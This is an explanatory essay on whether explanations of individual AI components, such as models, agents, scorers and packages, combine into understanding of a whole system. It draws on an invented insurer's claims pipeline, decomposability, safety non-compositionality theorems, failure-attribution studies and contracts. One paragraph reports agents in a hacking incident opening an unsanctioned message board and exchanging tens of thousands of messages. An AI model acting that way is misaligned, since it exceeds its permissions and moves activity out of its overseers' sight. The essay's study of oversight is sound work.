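# Do partial explanations of many AI components add up to collective understanding?

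## What would it mean to understand a system made of many AI components?

An AI system in everyday use is usually built from parts made by several organisations. One company trains a large model, another adapts it to a particular job, a third connects it to databases and payment tools, and all three rely on free software maintained by people they have never met. Specialists study many of these parts, some very closely. But people who understand one part seldom understand the next, and it isn't obvious that their separate accounts add up to anyone understanding the whole.

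A *model* is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Developers pre-train it on enormous amounts of text, images or sound, then *fine-tune* it on a narrower set of examples, such as medical scans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey backed by 29 governments, distinguishes models from *systems*. It classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and control flow. An *agent* is a model that uses a scaffold to work towards a goal through many steps, with little human supervision.

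A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model on which many developers build, and a *derived system* is whatever they build on it by fine-tuning, prompting or adding tools. A *component* is any part that someone can study separately, and a *component explanation* is the resulting account of that part. What counts as one component depends on who is looking at the system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which looks like a finished application to an outside auditor, a single component to a developer who integrates it, and a series of components to the company that runs it.

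### An insurer's claims service

Take an invented insurer that pays household claims automatically. A customer fills in a form, types the amount they want back and uploads a photo of the repair invoice. Five kinds of component then come into play:

- a foundation model from an AI laboratory;
- a document model, which a specialist company made by fine-tuning the laboratory's model on scanned invoices, and which picks out the date, the name of the repair firm and the amount;
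- a fraud scorer from an outside vendor, which gives each claim a number from 0 to 100;
- a payment agent, which the insurer's own engineers built by putting a scaffold around the foundation model, and which can send bank transfers;
- about 400 open-source packages (free software that anyone may inspect and reuse), which move data between the other parts. The engineers chose perhaps forty of these. The rest came along because the chosen ones need them.

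Real insurers run similar services. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which since July 2025 has handled Australian claims for food that spoiled in power cuts. It has seven agents: planner, cyber, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit. The audit agent summarizes the other agents' decisions, and a human employee then decides whether to pay. The employee therefore works from one component's account of the others, which seems acceptable for claims that rarely exceed 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Allianz is also developing claims agents with the AI laboratory Anthropic for several uses, including motor and health insurance.

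In the invented service, knowledge lies roughly like this:

| Part | Who knows it best | What they know | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Researchers at the laboratory | How they trained it, its test results, some of its internal mechanisms | What customers have changed in it and attached to it |
| Document model | Engineers at the document company | Error rates for each type of scan | What happens to its output afterwards |
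| Fraud scorer | Data scientists at the vendor | Which inputs raise the score, and by how much | Where the inputs come from |
| Payment agent | The insurer's software team | Its instructions, tools and thresholds | How the score and the amount came about |
| Open-source packages | Their maintainers, many of them volunteers | What each function does | Who uses the package, and for what |
| Service as a whole | The claims manager | Payment totals, complaints, delays | Why any particular payment happened |

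Nobody in the table sees all the parts and how they affect one another. Neumann and Singh think this is usual, since each party can generally see and control only what it manages itself. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow from it to anything built from it. The maker of a component normally knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and rarely the rest of the graph. This allows what Hopkins and colleagues call hidden interactions. Suppose the fraud vendor used the laboratory's foundation model to label its training data. The insurer believes it has two independent checks on a forged invoice, but both derive from one model and may well miss the same forgeries.

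Better documentation would help companies understand some of the risks in the AI they use, though probably not all. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may be unaware of these risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies, so they first appear when the customer switches the system on.

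When people staffed a claims department, a manager who wondered why it had paid a strange claim could ask the clerk, although the department still had blind spots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger argument about institutions' dependence on people. It argues that economies and states currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Official decisions might become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any remaining review might depend on yet more AI. Institutions can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its own local specification. One remedy the paper proposes is to require AI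 systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans.

Their case rests on incentives and historical analogy, and it could be wrong about how far the process goes. People may also understand a decision without being able to influence it, as when a policyholder understands a refusal but has no way to change it. Still, it is hard to see how people could correct an institution on purpose if nobody could tell why it acted as it did.

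### Understanding and its near neighbours

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* offers a minimal version that leaves most of the disputes open. To understand why something is the case, a subject needs:

1. a representation of the fact and of the reasons that support it;
2. to have got it right, meaning that the fact is true or that the representation accurately mirrors reality;
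3. to grasp the relationship between the fact and those reasons.

Boyd treats these conditions as necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, because one person may have more of the reasons than another or see more of the connections between them.

The third condition, grasping, is the most difficult. Boyd draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who explains grasping as a set of abilities. Someone who grasps why something is so can do some or all of the following: follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons, and give the right reasons for the original conclusion or a similar one. This account is useful here because an outsider can check whether someone has these abilities. For example, someone who grasps why a glass shattered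 on a tile floor should be able to say something sensible about what would have happened on carpet.

It also distinguishes understanding from having the information. The insurer could collect every manual, test report and log file on one server. It would have an accurate description of each part, but might employ nobody who had read two of those descriptions together.

Predicting a system's behaviour well is also different from understanding it. An analyst with five years of payment records may forecast next month's total to within one per cent while knowing nothing about how the service works. But if something upstream changes, the analyst can't tell which parts of the old pattern will still hold. Neumann and Singh see a related weakness in audits that treat a finished application as a black box, because the auditor sees the outcomes but not how they came about.

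*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. The insurer can get quite a lot of assurance without much understanding. It can run 10,000 old claims through the service, cap the size of payments and have a clerk check a sample every week. Understanding doesn't guarantee assurance either, because engineers who thoroughly understand a flaw have excellent grounds for thinking the service is unsafe.

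For many purposes, people probably want assurance and may reasonably want nothing more. But a test provides evidence only about the system as it was tested. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluation results may depend substantially on how the system is configured and how the test is set up. This matters for the claims service, which changes whenever one of its suppliers ships an update. Bengio and colleagues add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand the oversight as well.

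### Three meanings of "the explanations compose"

Suppose four component explanations of the claims service are all true, and that somebody has written each of them down:

- When a scan is too blurred to read, the document model leaves the invoice amount blank, which is safer than guessing.
- One of the open-source packages turns blank numbers into zeros.
- The fraud scorer looks at the invoice amount and gives small amounts low scores.
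- The payment agent pays at once when the score is low, and if the invoice amount is zero it uses the figure that the customer typed into the form.

Together, these rules mean that anyone who uploads a blurred invoice and types in €9,000 will receive €9,000, while the fraud check will have assessed a claim for €0. No component has malfunctioned, and each rule is defensible on its own. The flaw arises only when the rules are combined.

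People who hope that explanations of the parts will "compose" could be hoping for any of three things:

1. The explanations jointly imply how the whole behaves.
2. A group whose members hold the explanations can answer questions about the whole.
3. One person can grasp the result.

In this example the first claim is true, because the four statements together entail the bad payment, even if nobody has worked out that they do. That won't hold for every set of component explanations, and the formal conditions for it are fairly demanding. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, imagine an investigator who wants to know why a system of agents failed and who has a map of the important pixels from one part, a list of the important words from another and a log of actions from a third. These records share no common measure, so the investigator can't simply add them up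 to find the part at fault. The search is harder still because a mistake in perception may do no visible harm until it causes a failed action several steps later. Even where explanations share a format, Hopkins and colleagues found that an account pieced together from suppliers' explanations diverges further from the true end-to-end account as the chain gets longer.

The second claim can be true as well, if the right people meet. Put the four specialists in a room, ask what happens to a €9,000 claim with an unreadable invoice, and they can pass the case around the table and reach the correct answer in a few minutes. But someone has to ask. Boyd compares two car repair shops with equally skilled specialists, and a car that makes an odd noise because of a combined fault in its brakes and its wheel alignment. Both shops might send the car out quiet. Only the one whose mechanics communicate is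 likely to be able to explain what was wrong. (Whether it is then the shop that understands, over and above the mechanics, is a matter of dispute.)

The third claim fails, partly because there are so many combinations of behaviours to check. If the 400 packages have 20 documented behaviours each, there are 8,000 statements and about 170 trillion ways to pick four of them. A competent engineer would greatly reduce the work by following one claim through the service and looking only at the code it touches. Engineers use roughly the same method to find such faults after the money has been lost.

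Once someone has laid the four statements side by side, anybody can understand this particular failure. But the failure is only one consequence of the explanations, so understanding it doesn't show that the third claim was true. To understand the service equally well, a person would also need to understand what happens with duplicate claims, foreign currencies, customers with two policies and every other case in which one part's sensible rule interacts with another's, and to keep up as suppliers changed the parts. The explanations already imply all those answers, but no single person has them or could work them out on demand.

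### Four tests

Zhu and colleagues suggest judging explanations of agentic systems by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures better than before. The abilities Hills describes support a similar approach. For a system of many components, they suggest four tests, which apply equally to a person, a team or an institution.

The first is explaining a failure. "The agent paid because the score was low" is a true explanation of the €9,000 payment, but it explains little because it covers only one component. A passing answer connects the blurred scan, the zero, the score and the typed figure.

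Predicting the effect of a change is harder. Suppose the laboratory releases a new foundation model, the document company moves to it, and its document model starts filling in blurred amounts with guesses instead of leaving them blank. Someone who understands the service can tell that the zero-amount hole will mostly close and that wrong amounts will start to reach the fraud scorer. The analyst with five years of records can't predict this, because none of those records involve the new model. Upstream changes like this are a normal hazard, and Hopkins and colleagues note that they can break components further down the chain, sometimes in ways the downstream organisation cannot reverse.

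A third test is noticing missing information. The vendor's manual for the fraud scorer might not mention what happens when the amount is zero, or that the training labels came from the laboratory's model. The insurer's files could then be inadequate even if every sentence in them were true. To spot the gap, a reader needs some idea of what a complete account would contain, which is difficult to get from any one component.

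The final test is repair, which means fixing the fault while leaving the rest of the service working. The engineers could alter the package so that blanks stay blank, but the fraud scorer might then reject the claim as malformed, and the payment agent might resubmit it every few seconds. Repair also requires control, not only knowledge. Other users of the package may rely on the zeros, its maintainers may refuse the change, and, as Neumann and Singh observe, each party can alter only the components it manages. An insurer could therefore pass the other three tests and fail this one.

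## When do explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole?

In the claims service, four correct explanations jointly implied a €9,000 payment. This was easier to see because each rule started where another ended. In most systems it is harder to tell whether explanations of the parts imply the behaviour of the whole, and the answer depends largely on how strongly the parts affect one another.

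### Systems that almost come apart

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, took up this question in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours, but across the building in days. So over a few hours, a physicist can explain how temperatures change in one room while ignoring the others. Over several days, the physicist must account for the other rooms, but needs only their average temperatures.

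Simon called such systems *nearly decomposable* because the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. The claims service looks nearly decomposable if we measure interactions by the amount of data involved. The document model may do billions of calculations on a scan and then pass on only a date, a name and an amount. But the effect of a message depends little on its size. A small heat leak through a wall changes the temperature of the next room only slightly, whereas a single zero in the wrong field cost the insurer €9,000.

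The philosopher William Wimsatt asked when a property of the whole is a mere aggregate of what the parts contribute, and gave four conditions:

1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
3. Taking the system apart and putting it back together leaves it unchanged.
4. The parts neither reinforce nor inhibit one another.

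The mass of a pile of bricks meets all four conditions, but the strength of a wall made from the same bricks doesn't, because it depends on how the bricklayer arranged them. The running cost of the claims service is close to an aggregate, since an accountant can add up the suppliers' bills, but its rate of wrongful payments is far from one. Wimsatt thought that few properties meet all four conditions, but he did not conclude that the rest are inexplicable. An explanation of them has to include how the parts are organised.

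### Wiring, behaviour and tolerance

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) tries to define exactly what it takes for explanations to combine. The paper is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, so the parts it considers are pieces of one model. Its definitions are general enough to try on a system of several models.

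They first separate a system's wiring from its behaviour. The wiring is a diagram of boxes and wires that shows only which boxes feed into which. A map assigns each box a behaviour, such as a function or a matrix of learned numbers. This map must respect the wiring, so if one box feeds another, the behaviour of the pair must be the first box's behaviour followed by the second's.

Someone explaining a box in the diagram can label it directly in human terms, or can first work out what it does and then describe that in human terms. Gauderis and colleagues call an interpretation compositional only if both methods give the same description. Suppose the insurer's engineers have labelled one box "fraud check", but anyone who studied its behaviour would describe it as "checks whether the amount is large". The two descriptions differ, so the label is wrong. Describing behaviour alone isn't enough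 either, because it wouldn't distinguish two components that produce the same outputs by different mechanisms.

Whether explanations of the parts add up also depends on how the system is divided. In a worked example, a classifier names an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Describing it as one block takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into an animal part and a colour part that both read from a shared component takes 1,824. Removing the unneeded connection from the shared component to the colour part reduces the total to 1,744 and leaves two parts that a person can explain separately. Gauderis and colleagues warn that even perfect descriptions of the parts won't add up if the division is bad. This can be a problem in AI supply chains, where the division follows from what each company sells. The document company explains its document model because that is its product, but the product may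 not be a sensible unit of explanation.

A useful explanation leaves things out, so Gauderis and colleagues only require each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct its component's behaviour to within a tolerance, ε, under a chosen measure of distance. They add that reconstructing the components necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole, which is true if ε is zero. If ε is positive, it depends on how much the components amplify or shrink errors.

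Suppose each explanation in a chain of components is accurate to within 0.01 when it gets the same input as its component, and every component after the first doubles any error in its input. After one component the error is at most 0.01. The second component doubles that to 0.02 and its explanation adds up to 0.01, so the error is at most 0.03. After three components the bound is 0.07, and after n components it is 0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is 1.27 for seven components. If the final output is a probability, an error can't exceed 1, so the seven explanations together don't guarantee any accuracy.

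| What each later component does to an incoming error | Bound after seven components |
|---|---|
| Halves it | just under 0.02 |
| Passes it on unchanged | 0.07 |
| Doubles it | 1.27 |

These are worst cases. Real errors often partly cancel, but climate modellers know that this can make a poorly understood system look well understood. Some components are also worse than the table shows. If the payment agent pays whenever the fraud score is below 30, an explanation that predicts 29.99 when the true score is 30.00 gets the decision wrong, and no fixed multiplier describes how such a small error changes the decision.

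Gauderis and colleagues set the tolerance for each component but give no rule for how errors grow along a chain. Elsewhere, when they replace one division of a model with another, they apply the tolerance to the output of the whole diagram. They point out that matching every part separately misses patterns that span several parts, while matching only the whole makes it hard to tie a claim to any particular part. They also allow researchers to measure faithfulness only on natural data, which is reasonable for a single component. But in a chain of explanations, each one receives the slightly wrong output of the one before, which may not look much like natural data.

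So an accuracy figure for each explanation isn't enough to guarantee anything about the chain. Whoever combines the explanations also needs to know how much each component magnifies errors in its input. A supplier could often measure this, but has little reason to unless a customer asks.

### The combination needs its own explanation

Even exact explanations of every part can fail to explain how the parts combine. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical model in which one part turns a patient's age into a risk factor and another does the same for blood pressure. Someone could explain both parts completely and still not know whether the model adds the two factors, multiplies them or does something more complicated.

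Suppose the age factor is 4, and treatment would lower the blood pressure factor from 3 to 2. The model's total would fall from 7 to 6 if it adds the factors, or from 12 to 8 if it multiplies them. A doctor can't tell from either part how much treatment would lower the total.

Merry and colleagues therefore ask for two kinds of annotation. An annotation is a claim about a piece of the model, supported by evidence such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment in which researchers remove the piece and see what changes. A leaf annotation explains a single piece, while a *composition annotation* explains how pieces combine where their outputs meet and needs its own evidence. The annotations form a tree, with a claim about the whole model at the top. A complete explanation must cover every piece and every required combination.

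Merry and colleagues report a full explanation of this kind for PREDICT, a statistical model of heart disease risk that clinicians in New Zealand use. So the standard can be met, at least for a fairly transparent type of model. They treat the standard as a sufficient test, and don't claim that a model that fails it can't be explained.

When several companies build a system, it is unclear who should write the composition annotations. The junction between the fraud scorer and the payment agent is not part of either supplier's product. The insurer's software team is the obvious candidate, but it didn't build the scorer and may not know what the score means for unusual claims. The framework is also technically hard to apply to agents, because it assumes that data flows through the model in one direction, without loops, whereas an agent uses the result of one action to choose the next. An engineer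 can unroll a finished run into a long one-way graph and annotate that, but the next run may produce a different graph.

### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

A missing explanation of the combination matters most when the combination is dangerous. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules about which capabilities together produce others. The central theorem needs only three capabilities and one rule. As a concrete version of Spera's abstract example, suppose one agent can read customers' medical records and another can email anyone. Together they can send medical records to outsiders, which is forbidden and which neither agent can do alone.

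The calculation behind this is the *closure* of a set of capabilities. It starts with the capabilities the system has, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. Neither agent alone meets all the rule's conditions, so the closure for each contains only its original capability. Together they do meet the conditions, so the rule adds the forbidden capability to the set. This can't happen if every rule has a single condition, because then at least one of the two agents could reach alone any capability that the pair can reach.

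The same procedure finds the flaw in the claims service. Given a blurred scan and a typed claim of €9,000, the four rules fire one after another, and the payment appears in the fourth round. The process stops after three rounds if the typed figure is missing, and it never starts if there is no blurred scan.

Spera says that the mathematics is old. Logicians have known the underlying fact since at least the 1970s, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The new parts are the application to AI agents and the conclusion that a company can't certify a system by certifying its components one at a time.

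Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and found at least one such joint dependency in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% in one dataset and 36.5% in the other. A rule-based program identified many of the dependencies, human annotators checked a sample, and a replication on two further datasets is still pending. A joint dependency is usually harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% therefore shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in tool use, but it is not an estimate of how often safe components make an unsafe system.

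The same framework also offers a way out. Once somebody has written the rules down, a computer can find the closure of any proposed combination in time roughly proportional to the size of the rulebook. An insurer could run this check every time it considered letting two agents work together. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, also suggests listing the smallest dangerous combinations in advance and checking each new team of agents against the list. The list could be extremely long. (Spera also classes the task of recognising a single entry as computationally intractable, which looks like a mistake. It takes one closure calculation for the set and one more for each member left out.)

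All this assumes the rules are known. A language model doesn't come with a list of everything it can do, and no supplier may have thought to write the rule that matters into a contract.

A simpler policy would be to approve agents individually and let any approved agents work together. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no list of approved agents can permit exactly the safe pairs. In their example, sender 1 transmits the number 1 and sender 2 transmits the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. All four are harmless alone. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that permits every safe pair must include all four agents. But that list also lets sender 1 work with receiver 1, which would trigger the dangerous program. A stricter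 list could still keep everyone safe, for example by banning all receivers, but it would also rule out some harmless pairs.

Franco and Gershenson also construct systems of agents so simple that an inspector could check every situation each one might face. Deciding whether the whole group is safe is still PSPACE-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The explanations of the individual agents are perfect and imply the answer, but working it out may take too long to be practical. These systems were designed as a worst case, and ordinary systems may be much easier to check.

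Behaviour passed between agents in a real hacking incident. One agent opened an unsanctioned message board, where about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Franco and Gershenson liken this to an infection. The comparison is loose, but someone who had studied one agent in isolation would hardly have predicted the exchange.

### How many interactions need studying?

Twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million groups of two or more. An engineer who spent a day on each group would need most of a working year for the pairs and about five more years for the triples.

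Most of these groups probably don't need separate study. If no component takes input from more than three others, there are at most 60 direct connections. Experience with ordinary software is also fairly encouraging. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures it examined, and no failure needed more than six. These conditions were mostly settings and inputs of conventional programs, so the result may not carry over to learned models that respond to free text.

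There is also a theoretical reason for optimism. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into a manageable number of pieces, each of which depends on only a few variables. So a division with few interactions exists, but it may not match the products that companies sell.

An engineer can fairly safely ignore the interaction between two components if neither influences the other, or if the influence is too weak to change any later decision. The wiring diagram helps with the first condition, but it may not show that two components derive from one foundation model and share its blind spots, or that they affect each other through shared memory, a shared server or a shared budget. Even a tiny influence can change a decision that is close to a threshold.

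Rarity is a poor reason to ignore an interaction if someone could cause it deliberately. Suppose one claim in 500 has an unreadable invoice, and one in 500 has a greatly inflated typed amount. If the two are independent, they occur together in one claim in 250,000, and a test on 10,000 old claims has only about a 4% chance of including such a case. But a fraudster who has discovered the interaction will submit both every time.

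### Finding the part that failed

If explanations of the parts added up, it should be possible to tell which part caused a failure. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues tried this on an image-captioning system whose parts recognised objects, wrote candidate captions and ranked them. The researchers had people correct the output of one part, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and measured how much the final captions improved. It was hard to tell which part was at fault, because an error could grow or disappear as it passed through the system.

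Researchers now try to do the same with agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step *decisive* if correcting it, and continuing the run from there, would have turned failure into success. Several steps may qualify, and by convention researchers count the earliest. In the claims service, the €9,000 payment would not have happened if the package had kept the blank, if the scorer had rejected the zero, or if the agent had ignored the typed figure. Any of the three would be a good place for a repair, but a benchmark would count only the first as correct. So some diagnoses that differ from the benchmark's answer may still reflect an understanding of the failure.

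Even so, current results are poor. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave language models transcripts of failed runs and asked which step went wrong. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and three other commercial models found the step in 43–52% of short transcripts, which average 9 steps, and in 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. They were better at naming the responsible agent, scoring up to 82% on the long transcripts. The percentages for long transcripts are consistent with a set of only 28, in which one transcript changes a score by more than three points. Newer models may well do better.

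Zheng and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick out the failing step from the internal activity of seven smaller models as they read transcripts. In one of them, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the step in 48% of short transcripts, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold information about the failure that they don't express in their answers. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled failures, while the prompted model had none. Still, the result is a good example of a system that contains the relevant information but can't use it to answer a question.

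A specially trained method can do much better on some failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the records of a run by fairly simple features of their wording. It found the exact step for 90.9% of errors that researchers had planted in otherwise working runs. On natural failures in a different benchmark it found 27.1%, which was still better than the rival methods tested. Part of the gap may be that planted errors are easier to find. The natural failures also came from longer runs, with about 27 steps each, compared with 6 records for the planted errors. There were also only 218 natural failures, compared with 6,257 planted ones, so the method had much less data to learn from.

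Duan and colleagues also found evidence in favour of studying parts. After their method selected a record, it had to classify the error. It identified the agent, the step and the kind of error all correctly in 77.5% of cases when given that record alone, compared with 69.3% when given the full run. In the full run, consequences of the error seem to have confused the diagnosis. So knowing the whole run isn't always an advantage, although someone has to search the whole run to find the right record.

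These results bear on the argument by Zhu and colleagues that explanations of components cannot account for an agent's complete run. One reason they give involves Shapley values, a common way to divide credit among inputs by testing every combination with and without each one. In an agent, most combinations make no sense, since a planner can't plan without a component that perceives. Scoring every incomplete combination as zero avoids this problem, but then a chain of five essential components gives each exactly a fifth of the credit, whatever happened in the run. They also point out that a busy service mixes the records of many users' requests. They offer these as arguments and report no experiment.

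Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Anyone with an exact account of every component, how the components are connected, the starting state and every response from the outside world could reproduce the run step by step, including any random choices the system had recorded. Franco and Gershenson make the related point that a group of agents, viewed as a whole, is a bigger agent. The claim is much more plausible for the explanations engineers actually have, which tend to show which pixels or words were important at one moment but not how the moments connect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and faulty system design, which no explanation of a single model would cover, did as much harm as the errors of individual models.

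The attribution experiments support Zhu and colleagues only indirectly. They show that diagnosing a failure from a transcript is hard, but nobody in them had explanations of the components. A direct test would give one group of engineers the transcript alone, a second group the component explanations as well, and a third group annotations of how the components combine. It would then compare how many failures each group could diagnose and repair.

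### Why a faithful explanation may be too long

Even if somebody combined exact explanations of every part into an exact explanation of the whole, the result might be too long to be useful to a reader. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all be true at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and that explanation is short.

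By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed program could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone liked. They measure performance by how improbable the AI considers the correct output, expressed as a number of bits, so that a good system has a low number. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. Leaving out some small terms, their result is:

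length of the explanation + improbability of the correct output ≥ complexity of the correct output

The proof relies on the fact that a faithful explanation provides all the AI's probabilities. Someone who has those probabilities needs only a few more bits to pick out the correct output, provided the AI gave it a high probability. The explanation and the extra bits together describe the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. If the correct output takes at least a million bits to describe and the AI's improbability score is 300,000 bits, the explanation needs about 700,000 bits. That is roughly 100,000 characters of plain text, or some forty pages, for the AI's behaviour on one input. An explanation that covers every input must be at least about as long as the longest explanation needed for any single input.

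Breaking the explanation into short chapters by different experts doesn't help, because the bound applies to their total length. A long but repetitive text doesn't help either, because a short rule could replace the repetition, and the theorem rules that out too.

The theorem does not give the length of explanation an actual system would need, because nobody can compute its measure of complexity in general. It also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an explanation could be if it were right about most things, and recommend that researchers explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use.

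That advice is sensible for a single model with a known use but harder to follow for a component, because what matters about a component depends on what other people connect to it. An engineer summarising the claims service's packages for a busy reader would very likely have left out the one that turns blanks into zeros.

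## Can contracts between components replace a view of the whole?

If nobody can hold an explanation of the whole claims service, the insurer could settle for asking each supplier for an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what a component guarantees provided that its surroundings meet certain conditions. The insurer could then check that the components' guarantees satisfy those conditions. Spera's theorem rules out certifying components one at a time, but a contract also sets conditions on the component's neighbours.

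The idea dates from the early 1980s. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy showed how to prove facts about a network of programs from separate proofs about each program. For programs that share memory, Cliff Jones required each program's specification to state how much interference the program could tolerate and how much it would cause. Amir Pnueli then adapted the approach to temporal logic, which he had earlier introduced into computer science to express claims about what is always or eventually true. Albert Benveniste and colleagues later brought this work together in *Contracts for Systems Design* (2018), as a method for industries in which many suppliers build one product.

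The basic rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Component M guarantees G, provided that its surroundings satisfy A.
2. Component N satisfies A, whatever its own surroundings do.
3. So M and N together guarantee G.

Different people can establish the two premises, and neither has to look inside the other's component.

### Euros and cents

Suppose the insurer's suppliers have written these two contracts:

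- **Document model.** Assumes that the scan is readable. Guarantees that the amount field holds the invoice total in euros.
- **Payment agent.** Assumes that the amount field holds the invoice total in cents. Guarantees to transfer exactly that total.

A customer with a €450 invoice receives €4.50 because the payment agent reads the document model's euro amount as cents. Neither supplier has broken its contract, since the document model's contract specifies euros and the payment agent's contract covers only amounts in cents.

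The standard formula for composing two contracts brings this out. If A₁ and G₁ are the first component's assumption and guarantee, and A₂ and G₂ the second's, the contract for the pair is:

assumption: (A₁ and A₂) or (A₁ and not G₁) or (A₂ and not G₂)

guarantee: (if A₁ then G₁) and (if A₂ then G₂)

The last two parts of the assumption cover cases in which a component has broken its own contract, so the pair's guarantee has failed anyway. As long as both components keep their contracts, only "A₁ and A₂" matters. But one component's guarantee may satisfy the other's assumption. If the document model delivered cents, it would satisfy the payment agent's assumption, and the pair would need only a readable scan from outside. Because it delivers euros, the two assumptions can't both be true while the document model works properly, unless the invoice is for zero. A computer can detect this conflict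 before the insurer pays anyone.

It can do so only if both suppliers wrote down the unit. If both contracts describe the amount only as a number, they are compatible and the customer still gets €4.50. The unit is then an unwritten *context assumption*, a condition on a component's surroundings that its guarantee depends on, recorded or not. The €9,000 payment had a similar cause. The payment agent relied on the fraud scorer having assessed the amount it was about to pay. If someone had written that down, the check would have failed, because the scorer assessed only the amount on the invoice.

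### Contracts that depend on each other

In the basic rule, N does not depend on M, but real components often depend on each other, which can make the reasoning circular.

If two components each copy the other's output at the same instant, each guarantees that its output is zero whenever its input is zero. These guarantees don't establish that both outputs are always zero, because both could be 7, with each component copying the other's 7.

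The usual remedy, which goes back to Misra and Chandy, is to require each component to keep its guarantee for one time step longer than its surroundings have kept the assumption. If copying takes one step and both numbers start at zero, they are zero after the first step, therefore after the second, and so on.

Contracts that depend on each other can guarantee that something bad will never happen, but they don't always guarantee that something good will eventually happen. Suppose the payment agent will pay once the fraud scorer has cleared the claim, and the scorer will clear it once the agent has opened a payment. Both can keep their contracts by waiting forever. To guarantee that the customer gets paid, an engineer has to show that one of them will act first.

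### A sound component on a different rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is moving. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could quickly restart the countdown after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would have software in common.

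The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value didn't fit. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. An identical backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

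The engineers had considered such errors and protected four of seven comparable variables. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected, partly to save processor time and partly because they thought those values could never get too large, which was true on Ariane 4.

At least two other context assumptions failed within about a second. One was that errors come from random hardware faults, which would justify shutting down a unit after an error because the backup would probably still work. Shutting down makes no sense when the error comes from software that both units run on the same inputs. Another assumption was that everything the main computer received from the unit was a measurement.

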